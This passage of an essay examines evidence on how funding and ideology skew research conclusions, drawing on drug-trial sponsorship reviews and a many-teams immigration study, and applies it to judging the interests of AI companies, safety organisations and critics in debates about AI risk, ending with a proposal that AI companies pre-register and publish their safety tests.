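The effect in medicine is usually much smaller. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. The review combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results for effectiveness 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, we'd expect about 64 of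 every 100 sponsored ones to find the same. Some of this difference may not be due to bias, because companies may be good at choosing treatments that work. A reader who ignored the tobacco industry's reviews would have missed almost no good evidence, but sponsored drug studies contain a lot of it.

Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks of a study's quality didn't explain the difference. If anything, the sponsored studies were better at keeping doctors and patients from knowing which treatment each patient received. Reading a paper carefully therefore may not make its author's interests irrelevant, because a company can run an excellent trial against a weak competing treatment, or run several trials and publish the best. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator with what appeared in journals. The regulator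 considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three were clearly reported as disappointing.

Politics can also influence researchers who have no money at stake. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined a project in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be relaxed or toughened. The teams fitted 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. The teams analysed the data in different ways, and other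 participants gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction.

Ideology was not randomly assigned here, so something else about the teams could explain part of the difference in their results. Ideology also accounts for little of the disagreement. In an earlier analysis of the same project, Breznau and many of the participants (2022) found that researchers' prior beliefs and expertise barely predicted their results, and that more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after they had coded every analytical decision they could identify. Both findings can be right, because here too an average effect explains little about any one team's result.

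### Whose word to discount

These studies give a better reason to discount someone's testimony than a story about that person's childhood does. They compare how people with and without an interest answer the same question, and they specify in advance which answer the interest should favour. For passive smoking, the right answer is also known, so we can tell that the affiliated authors were wrong, not just that they disagreed with everyone else. Anyone can also look up a grant or a shareholding, whereas a critic usually has to guess how a stranger's childhood affected her.

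An explanation based on money deserves more weight than one based on childhood because it has better evidence, not because money is a worse influence. Nobody has found errors on this scale among people with a particular upbringing. If researchers had, the childhood explanation would deserve just as much weight.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of funding on conclusions about AI risk either. The obvious way to do it would be to copy the Cochrane review and compare the results of safety tests that AI companies run on their own models with the results independent evaluators get from the same models. Until someone does this, we don't know whether the effect of funding on AI research is closer to its effect on tobacco research or on ordinary drug research.

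We can still be more confident about some interests than others. A company that wants to sell a model clearly gains if the model passes its safety test. It's less clear what a company gains from talking about extinction, since critics accuse companies of raising alarm to advertise their products or keep out competitors, but also of hiding dangers to avoid regulation. A listener who doesn't know whether a company gains more by exaggerating the danger or by playing it down can trust its word less, but can't tell in which direction to correct it.

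Safety organisations have interests too, and many would struggle to raise money if donors decided that AI was harmless. The fellowship that supplied most of Field's safety researchers also funded the survey, and the suggestion that sceptics haven't read enough about safety suits an organisation that trains people in it. But Field also reported that the warnings made no significant difference, which is a less convenient result for that organisation. Open Philanthropy has spent heavily on reducing AI risk, and the collaboration it paid for found that well-informed sceptics stayed sceptical. Findings that a funder would probably not have chosen are more credible, just as a shareholder's worry is.

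Critics of AI safety compete with its proponents for grants, students and politicians' attention. Metcalf complains that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asks what other views of AI this leaves room for. The question is reasonable, but people who hold those other views would benefit if the money went elsewhere. Some critics also have books to sell or a long public record of calling the danger imaginary.

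A reader of the institute's summary argued that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased than superforecasters do, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That seems plausible, though a superforecaster may also have a reputation for sobriety to protect. Nobody has measured how feeling important affects forecasts of extinction, so this explanation is still closer to the stories about childhood than to the tobacco study.

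Medicine has found partial remedies that don't require deciding who is honest. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't register before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide trials that failed. An AI company could likewise announce its safety tests before running them and then publish every result. Outsiders would then know how many tests the model had failed, even if the company's staff were as worried, rich or close-knit as before.
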